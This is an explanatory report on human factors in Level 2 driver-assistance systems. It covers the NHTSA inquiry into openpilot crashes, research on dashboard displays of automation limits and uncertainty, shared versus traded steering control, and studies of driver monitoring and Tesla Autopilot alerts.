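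In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford to reply within 90 days. When it issued the new recommendation, the NTSB had already rated NHTSA's position on crash data as unacceptable because the agency had not acted on similar recommendations since 2017 and had dropped a planned rule change in 2025. The NTSB was more satisfied with NHTSA's work on driver monitoring. In July 2025, NHTSA officials had told the NTSB that they had enough expertise to develop performance standards without SAE International, which had shown little interest in helping. NHTSA presented the first results of its research that November.

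### NHTSA's inquiry into openpilot

In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating similar crashes involving a combined system that drivers install themselves. The company comma.ai sells a device that connects to a car's electronics and controls speed and steering with openpilot, the open-source software used in Wang and Zhou's takeover recordings. The device is in more than 30,000 vehicles, according to TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe*.

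*NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on September 21 into openpilot and three models of the device that runs it. The investigation concerns five crashes in which cars hit slow or stopped vehicles in their own lane, killing three people and injuring eleven. The devices were switched on or controlling the car in several of the crashes. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), says that after a first look at the data, NHTSA thought openpilot might not adequately detect and respond to slow or stopped vehicles.

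One of the crashes appears to be a collision in Louisiana in February 2026. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), describes how a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car that had stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. As in the San Antonio crash, a car hit a stopped vehicle while the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Like BlueCruise, openpilot uses a camera to check whether the driver is distracted.

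Comma.ai is more open about this weakness than Ford's manual was. It states on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane may affect openpilot's cruise control and that openpilot limits how hard it brakes, according to IT之家. But while BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on approved highways, drivers can use openpilot on any road, with a set speed of up to 90 mph, even though it doesn't recognise traffic lights or stop signs, according to 快科技.

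Anyone can modify openpilot's code. The Toyota in Louisiana was running FrogPilot, a version by outside developers, and NHTSA is trying to determine which of the other cars had modified software. 快科技 reports that some modified versions bypass safety restrictions in the official one. If modified software contributed to the crashes, a fix to comma.ai's official version might not reach the drivers who need it.

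The inquiry is at an early stage, and NHTSA has not concluded that openpilot is defective. The accounts published so far cover what openpilot failed to detect, but do not establish where the drivers were looking or whether they expected the car to stop.

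## Displays that tell the driver what the system is doing

A driver who supervises a combined system needs to know which functions are on, what the car has detected, how near it is to its limits and what it will do next. Endsley's 2018 slides list similar questions that a person should be able to answer before trusting automation: whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it was programmed for the situation, and whether its actions will achieve what the person wants. An icon showing which functions are on provides little of this information. In the Williston crash, an icon showing that Autopilot was on would have been correct until impact, even though the car could not handle a truck crossing the road.

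Aviation has had rules about this for longer. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls for automated systems to keep users informed of their mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or loss of performance. It also calls for systems to tell users when they have manually selected a potentially unsafe mode. A driver who presses the accelerator while Autosteer is on, as McGee did at Key Largo, has arguably selected one. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, argue that interface design matters even more once the driver is no longer actively controlling the car.

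### A triangle that grows as the gap closes

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, built a display that continuously showed how close adaptive cruise control was to its limits. A small dashboard screen showed a yellow shape that moved and stretched as three quantities changed.

| Part of the display | Quantity | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How high the shape sits on the screen | Gap in seconds | Distance ÷ own speed |
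| Height of the shape | Looming | Closing speed ÷ distance |
| Width of the shape | Closing speed | Own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead |

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15. The time gap is 1.5 seconds, the closing speed is 5 metres per second and the looming is 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17 per second. If the vehicle ahead slows to 10 metres per second before the distance has changed much, the closing speed and the looming both double, so the shape grows wider and taller. On the road, these cues often change too gradually at first for a driver to notice.

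The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, while the car was catching up with the vehicle ahead or matching its speed, and it became a trapezoid when that vehicle pulled away. Fixed dashed lines marked a gap of 1.5 seconds and cruise control's maximum braking of 0.28 g, a third of the car's braking power. If the triangle grew past those lines, the driver had to brake. The shape faded from yellow to grey in rain, and it froze whenever the radar lost the vehicle ahead.

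Twenty-four people drove a simulator in Iowa, half with the display and half without. On two of their four 20-minute drives, they could switch cruise control on and off as they liked. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked about three times as hard as cruise control could. In rain, the radar lost the vehicle ahead for half a second to five seconds, and the car sped up towards 55 mph. Each drive had up to 44 such failures, from barely noticeable to clearly dangerous.

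In traffic, drivers with the display had no collisions, while drivers without it had five. Drivers with the display also braked sooner and more often. Their response times were about the same regardless of how severe the failure was, while the other drivers responded more slowly to more severe failures.

The display affected how drivers stepped in more than how much they used cruise control. When the cruise control was working properly, both groups had it on about two-thirds of the time. Both used it less as the failures got worse, and were slow to return to it as conditions improved. Seppelt and Lee classified the 163 times that drivers switched it off as safe or unsafe interventions, based mainly on how much time was left. Drivers with the display made 38 safe interventions and those without it made 27, but each group made 49 unsafe ones. The difference between the groups in the proportion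 of safe interventions was not statistically significant. The display seems to have prompted some extra early interventions without eliminating the late ones.

In rain, the display did not help drivers respond to failures, partly because they mostly switched cruise control off and so met few failures. Seppelt and Lee also think the fading colour made it harder to notice when the shape froze. A more basic problem is that the display depended on the same radar that was failing. It could show the driver that the system was working poorly, but not an object that the system had missed. On Volvo's test track, such a display would have shown drivers nothing about the garbage bag itself.

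These drivers also had unusually good reasons to watch the gap. The researchers told them to keep it at 1.5 seconds and paid a bonus for precision, and failures occurred roughly every 16 seconds during spells of rain or heavy traffic. A driver who rarely encounters a failure might hardly look at the triangle.

### Continuous feedback compared with warnings

It is more useful to compare continuous feedback with the warnings that cars already give than with no information, since some information is likely to be better than none. Seppelt and Lee (2019) made this comparison in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, using 48 drivers in a simulator. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on adaptive cruise control more appropriately than those with separate warnings, stepped in proactively more often, and understood the system better.

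A warning appears only when something has gone wrong. A continuous display also shows the driver hundreds of ordinary approaches, so the driver learns what they look like. This fits Bainbridge's observation that people learn a process by using it and getting feedback. Seppelt and Lee concluded that cars should inform drivers instead of alerting them. It seems unwise to give up alerts altogether, though, because a driver looking at a phone can't see the display.

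Neither experiment included autosteer. In her 2009 dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt observed that adaptive cruise control, active steering and the driving environment all change and interact, which makes it hard to keep track of what the automation is doing. A display for a combined system would also have to show the steering's limits, such as how well the car can detect the lane lines and how sharp a bend it can manage, and how one system affects the other. At Mountain View, the 2006 display would have stopped showing the sedan ahead as the Tesla moved into the gore, just as it would have if the sedan had pulled far ahead on a clear road.

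### Showing how sure the car is

Some displays show how confident the automation is instead of how close it is to a fixed limit. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed this confidence as seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers who could see the bars took over faster and spent longer on other tasks. Both results are good in a car that lets the driver look away, but the second is a problem in a Level 2 car, where a full set of bars could encourage drivers to stop watching the road.

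In another simulator experiment, a highly automated car displayed a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who saw the symbol had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, and they better understood that it could fail. They also trusted it more, perhaps because they could see when it was uncertain. *Automation Transparency* reports a simulator study in which people adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty, so it can be useful for a display to show more levels than "sure" and "unsure".

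Uncertainty displays work only if the system can detect when its output is unreliable. One of the Model 3s that Bauchwitz and Cummings tested kept heading for the traffic cones, mostly without an alert. If its software had calculated a high probability that it had found the lane, an uncertainty display would have reassured the driver as the car approached the cones.

### What viewers understood of a Mercedes display

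In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) tested the display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Eighty people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and, after each one, answered questions about what the two systems had been doing. Half of the participants first got a short introduction to the icons. The researchers also showed half of the participants a simple layout and the others a complex one.

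Almost everyone could tell when cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Most struggled when the car had not yet detected a vehicle ahead because it was out of range. Without the introduction, most also had trouble telling when lane centering was inactive. The introduction helped many people notice this, though they often still couldn't explain why it was inactive. Neither the introduction nor the simpler layout helped with the undetected vehicle.

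In the two situations that require the driver to act, the display signals the problem by leaving something out. In one, the picture of the vehicle ahead disappears or never appears, and in the other, the lane lines vanish. To notice that a vehicle is missing, the driver has to compare the display with the view through the windshield.

A more detailed display might make this comparison easier. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers using Stop & Go Adaptive Cruise Control* compares three displays for a cruise control that works in stop-and-go traffic. All three helped drivers stay aware of the system's mode, but only the one modelled on a radar screen also showed where the detected vehicles were. However, studying a map of nearby traffic on the dashboard takes the driver's eyes off the road.

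The Mercedes videos may have made the display seem more effective than it would be on the road, because viewers weren't driving and knew they would be questioned. But they also couldn't feel the wheel or the brakes, which would have given a real driver more clues about what the system was doing.

### Owners who don't know what their car has

Some drivers don't know which assistance systems their car has. In *Do I have it?* (2026), Mohammad, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,487 American owners and lessees in mid-2025. All had cars from model year 2021 or later that, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue, came with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard equipment. Yet 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane-keeping assistance.

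People who were wrong or unsure often said they lacked information or had never tried the system. Those who were right and confident tended to mention having used it, clear feedback in the car, or an explanation from the dealer. These reasons are self-reported, so they don't prove that better feedback would have corrected the people who were wrong or unsure.

Every car in the survey had both systems, so Mohammad and colleagues could detect only drivers who didn't know about a system their car had. Someone who doesn't know that the car can steer is unlikely to rely on it to do so. Expecting help from a system that the car lacks is more dangerous, but the survey has no figure for that mistake. Lane-keeping assistance is also a broader category than autosteer, because it can include systems that only nudge the car back from a lane marking.

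Owners who use a system can still misunderstand its limits. In a simulator evaluation of adaptive cruise control for NHTSA, only two participants understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. A system's name can mislead people before they have seen a display. IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without mentioning the carmakers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

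### Why behaviour is weak evidence of mode awareness

A driver can know which modes a car has without knowing which one is active. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that researchers disagree about whether "mode awareness" covers both kinds of knowledge, and that there is no standard way to measure it. Many studies infer it from behaviour, such as where drivers look, what else they do while driving and how they react to a failure.

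Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who answers a text message while using a Level 2 system. The driver may believe that the car is in a mode that allows this, or may know that it isn't and text anyway. A clearer mode display would help only in the first case, where the driver is confused about the mode. The San Antonio driver seems closer to the second case, since he correctly told the police that BlueCruise was on.

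Correct behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of understanding, because a driver who is mistaken about the mode may do the right thing by luck or because the display prompted it. This applies to Seppelt and Lee's 2006 experiment. The researchers pointed out the dashed lines to drivers but didn't explain what they meant. Some drivers may have braked because a growing yield sign looked alarming, without understanding that cruise control had run out of braking power. That could still prevent a crash, but it would help less in a situation the sign didn't cover. The 2019 study is stronger on this point because it found better understanding as well as better responses.

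Plum and Shi recommend measuring mode awareness in several ways and treating it as a matter of degree. Asking drivers whether the steering is on can itself prompt them to check. In one experiment, people who used a more informative display gave more correct answers about their responsibilities and what they were allowed to do. This is encouraging, but answering questions correctly is easier than remembering the answers an hour into a trip. Across the wider research, Mohammad and colleagues found mixed results for interface designs, but consistent evidence that poor ones can make mode confusion worse.

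### Cruise control that runs on after the steering stops

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* includes guidelines for designing interfaces for automated systems. The main ones, according to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, are to use automation only where necessary and keep it simple and consistent. Designers are also advised to bring information together, fit it to the user's goals and mental model, make mode changes highly obvious, and let people understand and predict what the system does.

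These guidelines can apply to a Tesla driver who steers onto an exit ramp with the "Double Click" setting on. With that setting, steering manually turns off Autosteer but leaves cruise control on, set to 70 mph, for example.

The Tesla chimes when autosteer turns off, so the change is fairly obvious. But the driver also needs to know what is still running, and has to work that out from two separate icons. To follow the guideline on bringing information together, the display could use a single message to show what has stopped and what is still on, such as "You are steering. Speed control still on: 70 mph."

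A good display would also show why the automatic steering stopped. If it stopped because the driver turned the wheel, nothing is wrong with the car. If it stopped because the lane lines disappeared, the driver may not have been ready to take over, and in her slides Endsley specifically calls for support in such unexpected returns to manual control. In some cars, the cause also affects what happens next. Ford's BlueCruise can resume steering by itself after the driver has steered, so the driver needs to know whether to expect that.

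Better wording can't solve the remaining problems. A message can't guarantee that the car will slow down for the ramp, because the car may not. Nor can a display make the controls consistent as long as a setting determines which systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel. Switching off both every time would be simpler, but the car could then slow unexpectedly in fast traffic, as with "Single Click". A driver on a tight ramp also has little time to read a message.

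### Sound and touch

Reading any display takes the driver's eyes off the road, so some designers prefer "display by exception", in which information appears only when the automation fails. To test whether their continuous display overloaded drivers, Seppelt and Lee had them answer spoken questions about restaurants as they drove. In rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average and drivers without it in 4.1 seconds, with no significant difference in accuracy. The display seems to have saved mental effort. But the questions didn't require drivers to look at anything, and the experiment didn't measure where they looked.

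Drivers may also stop noticing a display that nearly always looks the same. The evaluation for NHTSA suggested moving the cruise control icon to a more visible place, but that may not be enough. One of the Southampton drivers let go of the wheel although the display showed that Autopilot had not started. Mueller and colleagues found that training helped people detect notices that might call for action, but not those that showed a lasting state. The experiments with triangles and uncertainty bars can't show whether drivers would still look at these displays after six months.

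Sound reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere. In the second part of their 2019 study, Seppelt and Lee compared continuous visual feedback, continuous sound and both together, and the combination worked best. Some cars make a sound when they no longer detect the lane or the vehicle ahead, but drivers often find such alerts annoying, according to IIHS. A chime is also brief, so a driver who misses it has only the icon. A continuous sound can show a lasting state, but it has to be distinctive. In the Southampton town simulation, some drivers ran a red light despite a change in the car's sound.

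Drivers can feel some changes without any display, such as the car slowing when adaptive cruise control brakes or switches off. On an exit ramp they may get no such cue, because the car can keep its speed. When autosteer disengages, a driver holding the wheel can feel the force on it change, but a driver with both hands off the wheel has to see or hear that the steering has stopped.

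## Steering shared between driver and car

A driver who holds the wheel can feel what autosteer is doing without looking at a display. Shared steering builds on this by having the driver and the system steer at the same time through the same wheel, which keeps the driver physically involved. The alternative is traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. Tesla's Autosteer, for example, switches off when the driver turns the wheel firmly enough.

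### How two torques turn one wheel

In a car with shared steering, the system compares where the car is heading with the path it should take. A motor then applies a torque, or turning force, to the wheel in the direction of that path. The driver feels the torque and can let the wheel turn, push the same way or push against it. The wheel responds to the sum. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, express this as an equation:

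inertia × angular acceleration + damping × angular speed = driver's torque + system's torque + road's torque

The left side describes how the wheel moves. The road's torque is mostly the tendency of the front wheels to straighten themselves.

Designers have to choose how hard the system pushes. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, used this formula:

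system's torque = K × (0.19 × sideways error + 3.8 × heading error)

The sideways error is the distance from the intended path at a point 0.3 seconds ahead, and the heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the path's direction 0.7 seconds ahead. The gain, K, sets the strength of the guidance. Wang and colleagues tested gains of 0.5 and 1.0. A gain of 1.0 was half of what the system needed to steer through the test course by itself.

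Suppose the car is 0.5 metres to the right of the intended path and points 0.08 radians (about 4.6 degrees) too far right. With distances in metres and angles in radians, the part in brackets comes to about 0.4. The driver wants to stay on the right to keep clear of a truck, and pushes the wheel right with a torque of 0.3 newton metres, about what an apple hanging from the rim would produce. The table leaves out the road's torque.

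| | K = 0.5 | K = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's torque | 0.2 N m left | 0.4 N m left |
| Driver's torque | 0.3 N m right | 0.3 N m right |
| Sum | 0.1 N m right | 0.1 N m left |

The same push from the driver overrules the system at the weaker setting but not at the stronger one. Even at the weaker setting, the system pushes back harder as the car moves farther from its path. Wang and colleagues capped the system's torque at 5 newton metres so that the driver could always overrule it.

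Ten young men drove a simulator through a double lane change marked with cones, at a fixed 50 km/h. Their average steering torque was 1.10 newton metres without guidance, 0.79 with the weaker guidance and 0.60 with the stronger. But with the stronger guidance they turned the wheel farther, to a peak of 47 degrees in one direction instead of 40. Strong guidance therefore reduced the effort of steering but did not make it calmer.

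Wang and colleagues also tried guidance that weakened as the driver gripped the wheel harder. With this guidance, drivers ended the first lane change 28 cm from the lane's centre, compared with 44 cm without guidance. But they used only about 8% of their maximum grip, so the guidance gain would have stayed above 0.9 most of the time. It is therefore unclear how much adjusting the gain helped.

Disagreements are harder to handle when the driver and the system are steering for different lanes. Nishimura and colleagues detect this by checking whether each one's torque points the way the car is moving sideways. If only the driver's torque does, the driver is overruling the system, and the system reduces its gain. Once the gain falls to 30% of normal, the system treats the manoeuvre as a lane change and aims for the next lane. In a desktop simulator, this let drivers change lanes smoothly and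 still improved their lane keeping.

### Which cars let the driver steer along

IIHS included shared steering in the ratings of combined systems that it launched in March 2024. In the test described in its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), a driver on a straight road steers gently to within 30 cm of a lane marking, holds that position for at least five seconds and lets go. A system gets the top grade if autosteer stays on throughout, even if it applies less steering force while the driver steers. It gets a middling grade if autosteer pauses and resumes by itself within three seconds, and the lowest if the driver has to switch it on again.

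Of the first 14 systems that IIHS tested, only General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's two systems switched off autosteer when the driver steered, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Ford's BlueCruise stayed on, but Ford's slides describe it as going into standby when the driver steers, so a firmer turn than the one in the test probably still interrupts it.

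Shared steering requires more than a system that stays on while the driver steers. Some of these systems resist so strongly that drivers complain that the car is fighting them. Some carmakers have responded by making the resistance start high and fall quickly as the driver keeps turning.

### What owners expected and said they would do

In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2025), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 regular users of combined systems for IIHS to examine whether this design difference affects drivers. The users were divided almost equally among owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan or Infiniti vehicles. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), GM's system, unlike Tesla's Autosteer, can restart by itself, but only after the driver has returned to the centre of the lane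 and stopped steering, and sometimes with a delay.

The owners first watched a video of a driver steering from one side of a lane to the other. Most owners in each of the four groups thought their own system would stay on during this manoeuvre, but the Tesla and GM systems would not.

They then watched three highway scenes filmed from a car of their own make with the combined system on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup and trailer touching the lane line beside it. In the last, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane just before the car passed. Each table cell gives the percentages for these scenes in that order.

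| Make | Autosteer when the driver steers | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would have no hands on the wheel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | Switches off | 11, 27, 33 | 7, 8, 9 |
| GM | Switches off, may restart | 16, 33, 33 | 9, 10, 11 |
| Ford | Stays on | 22, 39, 44 | 11, 7, 7 |
| Nissan/Infiniti | Stays on | 22, 37, 41 | 4, 4, 3 |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted the steering answers for what owners said they would do without the system. Ford and Nissan owners were then 36% more likely than the other owners to say they would steer to one side on the clear road, 26% more likely with the steady pickup and 29% more likely with the weaving one. After a similar adjustment for how often owners usually drove hands-free, Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel beside the steady pickup and 48% less likely beside the weaving one, but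 there was no real difference on the clear road.

The 48% is a relative difference between two small shares. Beside the weaving pickup, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners would have had no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners. Shared steering also doesn't seem to have changed everyday habits much, since about a third of Ford and Nissan owners said they drove hands-free most or all of the time, a slightly larger share than among Tesla and GM owners.

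Mueller suggested that drivers may intervene less if autosteer switches off each time because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". Most owners misunderstood their system, but they could still get into the habit of leaving the wheel alone without being able to explain why. However, the owners chose their cars, and people who like to steer may have chosen different ones. The survey also recorded only what owners said they would do. In each group, 13% to 18% said they preferred to be involved in the steering, while at least two-thirds preferred to leave it to the system.

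### Silent failures while overtaking

An experiment can avoid the problem that different people buy different cars. In May 2026, George, Suryana and colleagues published *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a comparison of shared and traded control in a simulator at TU Delft. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual reality headset and drove along a two-lane country road, where they repeatedly had to overtake slower vehicles with traffic coming towards them. The car kept a constant 50 km/h, and drivers had no pedals.

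Each person made eight drives of under two minutes each, four with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Under shared control, the driver and the system could both push on the wheel throughout. Under traded control, the system gave up the wheel when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and began to take it back once the driver had stayed below that level for a second. At some point on every drive, the system steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle.

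With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, applied less peak force to the wheel, and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcycle. George and colleagues report these measures, not crash counts, so their results don't show that shared control prevented crashes.

The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but George and colleagues detected the driver's response differently in the two modes. Under shared control, they looked for the moment when driver and system began to push against each other, and under traded control, for when the system began to yield. A hand that only resisted the turning wheel might have counted as an early response under shared control. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because it was calculated the same way in both modes, and the advantage was smaller on that measure, at 0.35 standard deviations.

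After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". They tended to rate shared control higher for how much they felt in control, understood the system and worked with it, though George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. The more the driver and the system pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Unexpectedly, drivers who reacted later felt more in control, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how ready someone is to act.

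Drivers complained about both traded and shared control. Some felt the wheel pushing against what they wanted to do, and one described the car returning to its lane too early, which could have caused a crash. With traded control, several had trouble readjusting after control changed abruptly. With shared control, one driver felt less responsible when the car seemed to force a move. Drivers liked light torques that gave them a hint of what the system was about to do.

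Both controllers could have been better. The system followed a recorded path, never adapted to the driver, and gave no takeover requests. George and colleagues call their results preliminary. Drivers also knew that the system might fail and experienced eight failures in about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether shared control would keep them alert through months without a failure.

### Abbink, de Winter and Petermeijer

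De Winter and colleagues' *Shared control versus traded control in driving* grew out of lectures in which its three authors debated the two approaches in front of students over ten years. David Abbink defends shared control, Joost de Winter defends traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink mainly argues that a driver who is responsible for catching failures at any moment has to stay in the loop, and that traded control takes the driver out of it. He treats the quality of the automation as a separate matter, because the same software can either take over the wheel or push on it. He cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the steering failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone with traded control ran off the road.

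De Winter replies that a total failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that people kept in the loop can still make mistakes. He cites a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues of emergency steering around a pedestrian. When the automation worked and had sole control, it always avoided the pedestrian, but with shared control some drivers still crashed. When the experimenters made the automation steer into oncoming traffic, drivers with shared control could sometimes prevent a crash. De Winter assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and dangerously in 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

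This is a good argument for letting a car steer by itself in an emergency it has recognised, but a weaker one for everyday autosteer, where drivers mostly have to catch what the car has not recognised, like the stopped Honda in San Antonio. Bhardwaj and colleagues' traded control also disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not interfere. Abbink wants to leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act only when a driver no longer could, and de Winter accuses him of excluding an inconvenient counterexample. A car could have both shared steering and an emergency system, though the driver and the system might then push against each other in an emergency.

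De Winter raises three other objections to shared control. It improves lane keeping only slightly, in one experiment from an average of 8.7 cm off centre to 7.4 cm. Drivers in the same experiment also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106. Finally, shared steering can itself cause mode confusion, because the forces on the wheel are sometimes too faint for drivers to rely on them to tell whether the system is on.

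Petermeijer observes that imperfect automation is annoying whether control is traded or shared. In a test-track study that he took part in, the car steered too close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over and then had to drive manually, while those with shared control had to push against the wheel. The drivers preferred shared control. Petermeijer hypothesizes that traded control suits simple surroundings, where the car can request a takeover well in advance or bring itself to safety, and that shared control suits more complex ones, where the system's limits are unclear and the driver may have to act immediately. He also hypothesizes that people should drive manually in the most complex surroundings, such as a busy city centre.

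These criteria conflict for a Level 2 car on a motorway. The road is simple, which favours traded control, but the car cannot request a takeover for a hazard it has missed. In the crashes at Williston and San Antonio, the road was straight and the car did not request a takeover. Warning time therefore seems a better criterion than complexity, and it favours shared control while the driver has to supervise.

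### Attention or only hand contact

Petermeijer found little evidence for Abbink's claim that shared control keeps drivers mentally engaged, and warned that with long use drivers might be "hands-on" but "mind-off". The newer studies don't settle this, because George and colleagues measured steering but not where drivers looked, and Mueller and colleagues asked about hands and steering.

Whether shared steering keeps the driver's attention on the road probably depends largely on the gain, which sets how strongly the car guides the wheel. If the guidance is too weak to hold the lane by itself, the driver has to steer and therefore has to watch the road, as in manual driving. In an experiment Abbink describes, a car with guidance this weak stayed on the road without the driver's hands but kept its lane poorly. If the guidance is strong enough to hold the lane, the driver's hands can just follow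 the wheel. Most systems on sale are this strong. They allow the driver to steer but don't require it, and a straight highway needs little correction anyway. A torque sensor can't always show whether the driver is steering or following. Nishimura and colleagues note that when the system leads, their method can't distinguish a driver who goes along with it from one who resists.

Holding the wheel still helps when the steering goes wrong, as it did at Mountain View. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which drivers made quicker and smaller corrections if their hands were already on the wheel, and drifted farther from the lane's centre if they had been driving hands-free. When a stopped vehicle is in the lane, the wheel stays still, so drivers feel no warning through their hands. On Volvo's test track, making drivers hold the wheel had no clear effect on how many hit the object, though holding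 a wheel that the car turns differs from sharing the steering.

### Speed control remains automatic

Shared steering does not involve the driver in controlling speed. De Winter and colleagues point out that a driver who combines it with adaptive cruise control shares the steering but still trades speed control with the car. The experiments by George, Wang, Nishimura and their colleagues all fixed the car's speed, so none tested how drivers manage shared steering and adaptive cruise control together.

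In all four makes in the IIHS survey, braking switches off both speed control and automatic steering until the driver restarts them. If having to restart the system discourages drivers from steering, it could discourage them from braking too. When asked about driving beside the weaving pickup, 6% to 13% of each group said they would brake and stay behind it with the system on, while 11% to 19% said they would stay behind it when driving by hand. Mueller and colleagues did not test this difference, and the answer choices were worded differently, so it is only weak evidence that the system discourages braking.

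With shared steering, cruise control also stays on while the driver steers within the lane. This avoids the sudden slowing that can happen in a Tesla with "Single Click", but the driver still has to remember that the car is controlling its speed.

Abbink's laboratory developed a way to share speed control as well. The car uses the measurements behind adaptive cruise control to push back on the driver's foot through the accelerator pedal, instead of braking and accelerating by itself. Abbink reports that this reduces effort, increases the distance to the vehicle ahead and helps drivers respond faster when the automation fails. De Winter counters that drivers in one of his own experiments kept a slightly less steady gap with such a pedal than without it, and that drivers in an early study found the counterforce uncomfortable.

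## Driver monitoring and the rules that require it

Driver monitoring systems alert the driver or slow the car when the driver doesn't seem to be paying attention. They are meant for drivers who neither look at the display nor hold the wheel, since displays and shared steering can't help those drivers.

### What wheel sensors and cameras miss

A torque sensor measures the force turning the steering wheel. Hands resting lightly on the rim may not produce enough force to register, and a driver who does turn the wheel may still be looking at a phone. A capacitive sensor detects touch instead. This avoids needless alerts to drivers who are already holding the wheel, but it doesn't detect where they are looking.

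A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention because it tracks the eyes or head position, but it needs a clear view. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of 14 Tesla drivers. Trained analysts could not tell where the driver was looking in about a third of the clips, often because of darkness or sunglasses. A camera built for monitoring may get a clear view more often, but it can misjudge a driver even with a clear view, as the NTSB's test of a parked Ford showed.

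No sensor can detect the kind of mistaken expectation that probably led attentive drivers to crash on Volvo's test track. Some drivers also defeat monitors on purpose.

### How alerts escalate

Most systems start with a mild alert and make it more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. In the 2020 Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, the car first silently displayed a request to turn the wheel slightly and flashed a blue light at the top of the central screen. After up to 15 seconds it added a short tone, then two tones. In the last stage it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip. The car sometimes skipped stages.

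Audible alerts matter because a driver looking elsewhere won't see a message. Slowing the car limits the damage if the driver is unconscious and puts pressure on a driver who is ignoring the alerts. Most systems keep steering while they slow the car, since the driver appears not to be steering.

### How 14 drivers adapted to Tesla's alerts

The 14 drivers had never used a combined system. They each got a Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Autopilot monitored their attention only through the force on the steering wheel, because it did not yet use the cabin camera for this. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended in the silent stage.

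The table gives the estimated number of alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, and the number of lockouts.

| Week | Silent alerts only | Alerts that escalated | Lockouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the car made a noise, but they also triggered more alerts. Mueller and colleagues examined driver behavior from ten seconds before silent alerts to ten seconds after. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of this time that drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving and the share spent looking down or over the shoulder each rose by nine points.

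In both the first week and the last, drivers with their hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back after an alert. But by the last week, those who let go again did so about a second sooner after the alert ended. They seem to have used the alert to time how long they could do something else.

The silent alerts also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time in the ten seconds before an alert and 56% during it. Their gaze returned almost to normal afterwards. An alert about a driver's hands can therefore briefly distract someone who was watching the road.

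Lockouts became rarer, but one driver had 12 of the 16, so the trend mostly reflects that driver. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to restart Autopilot on the same trip, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. They may not have understood the message.

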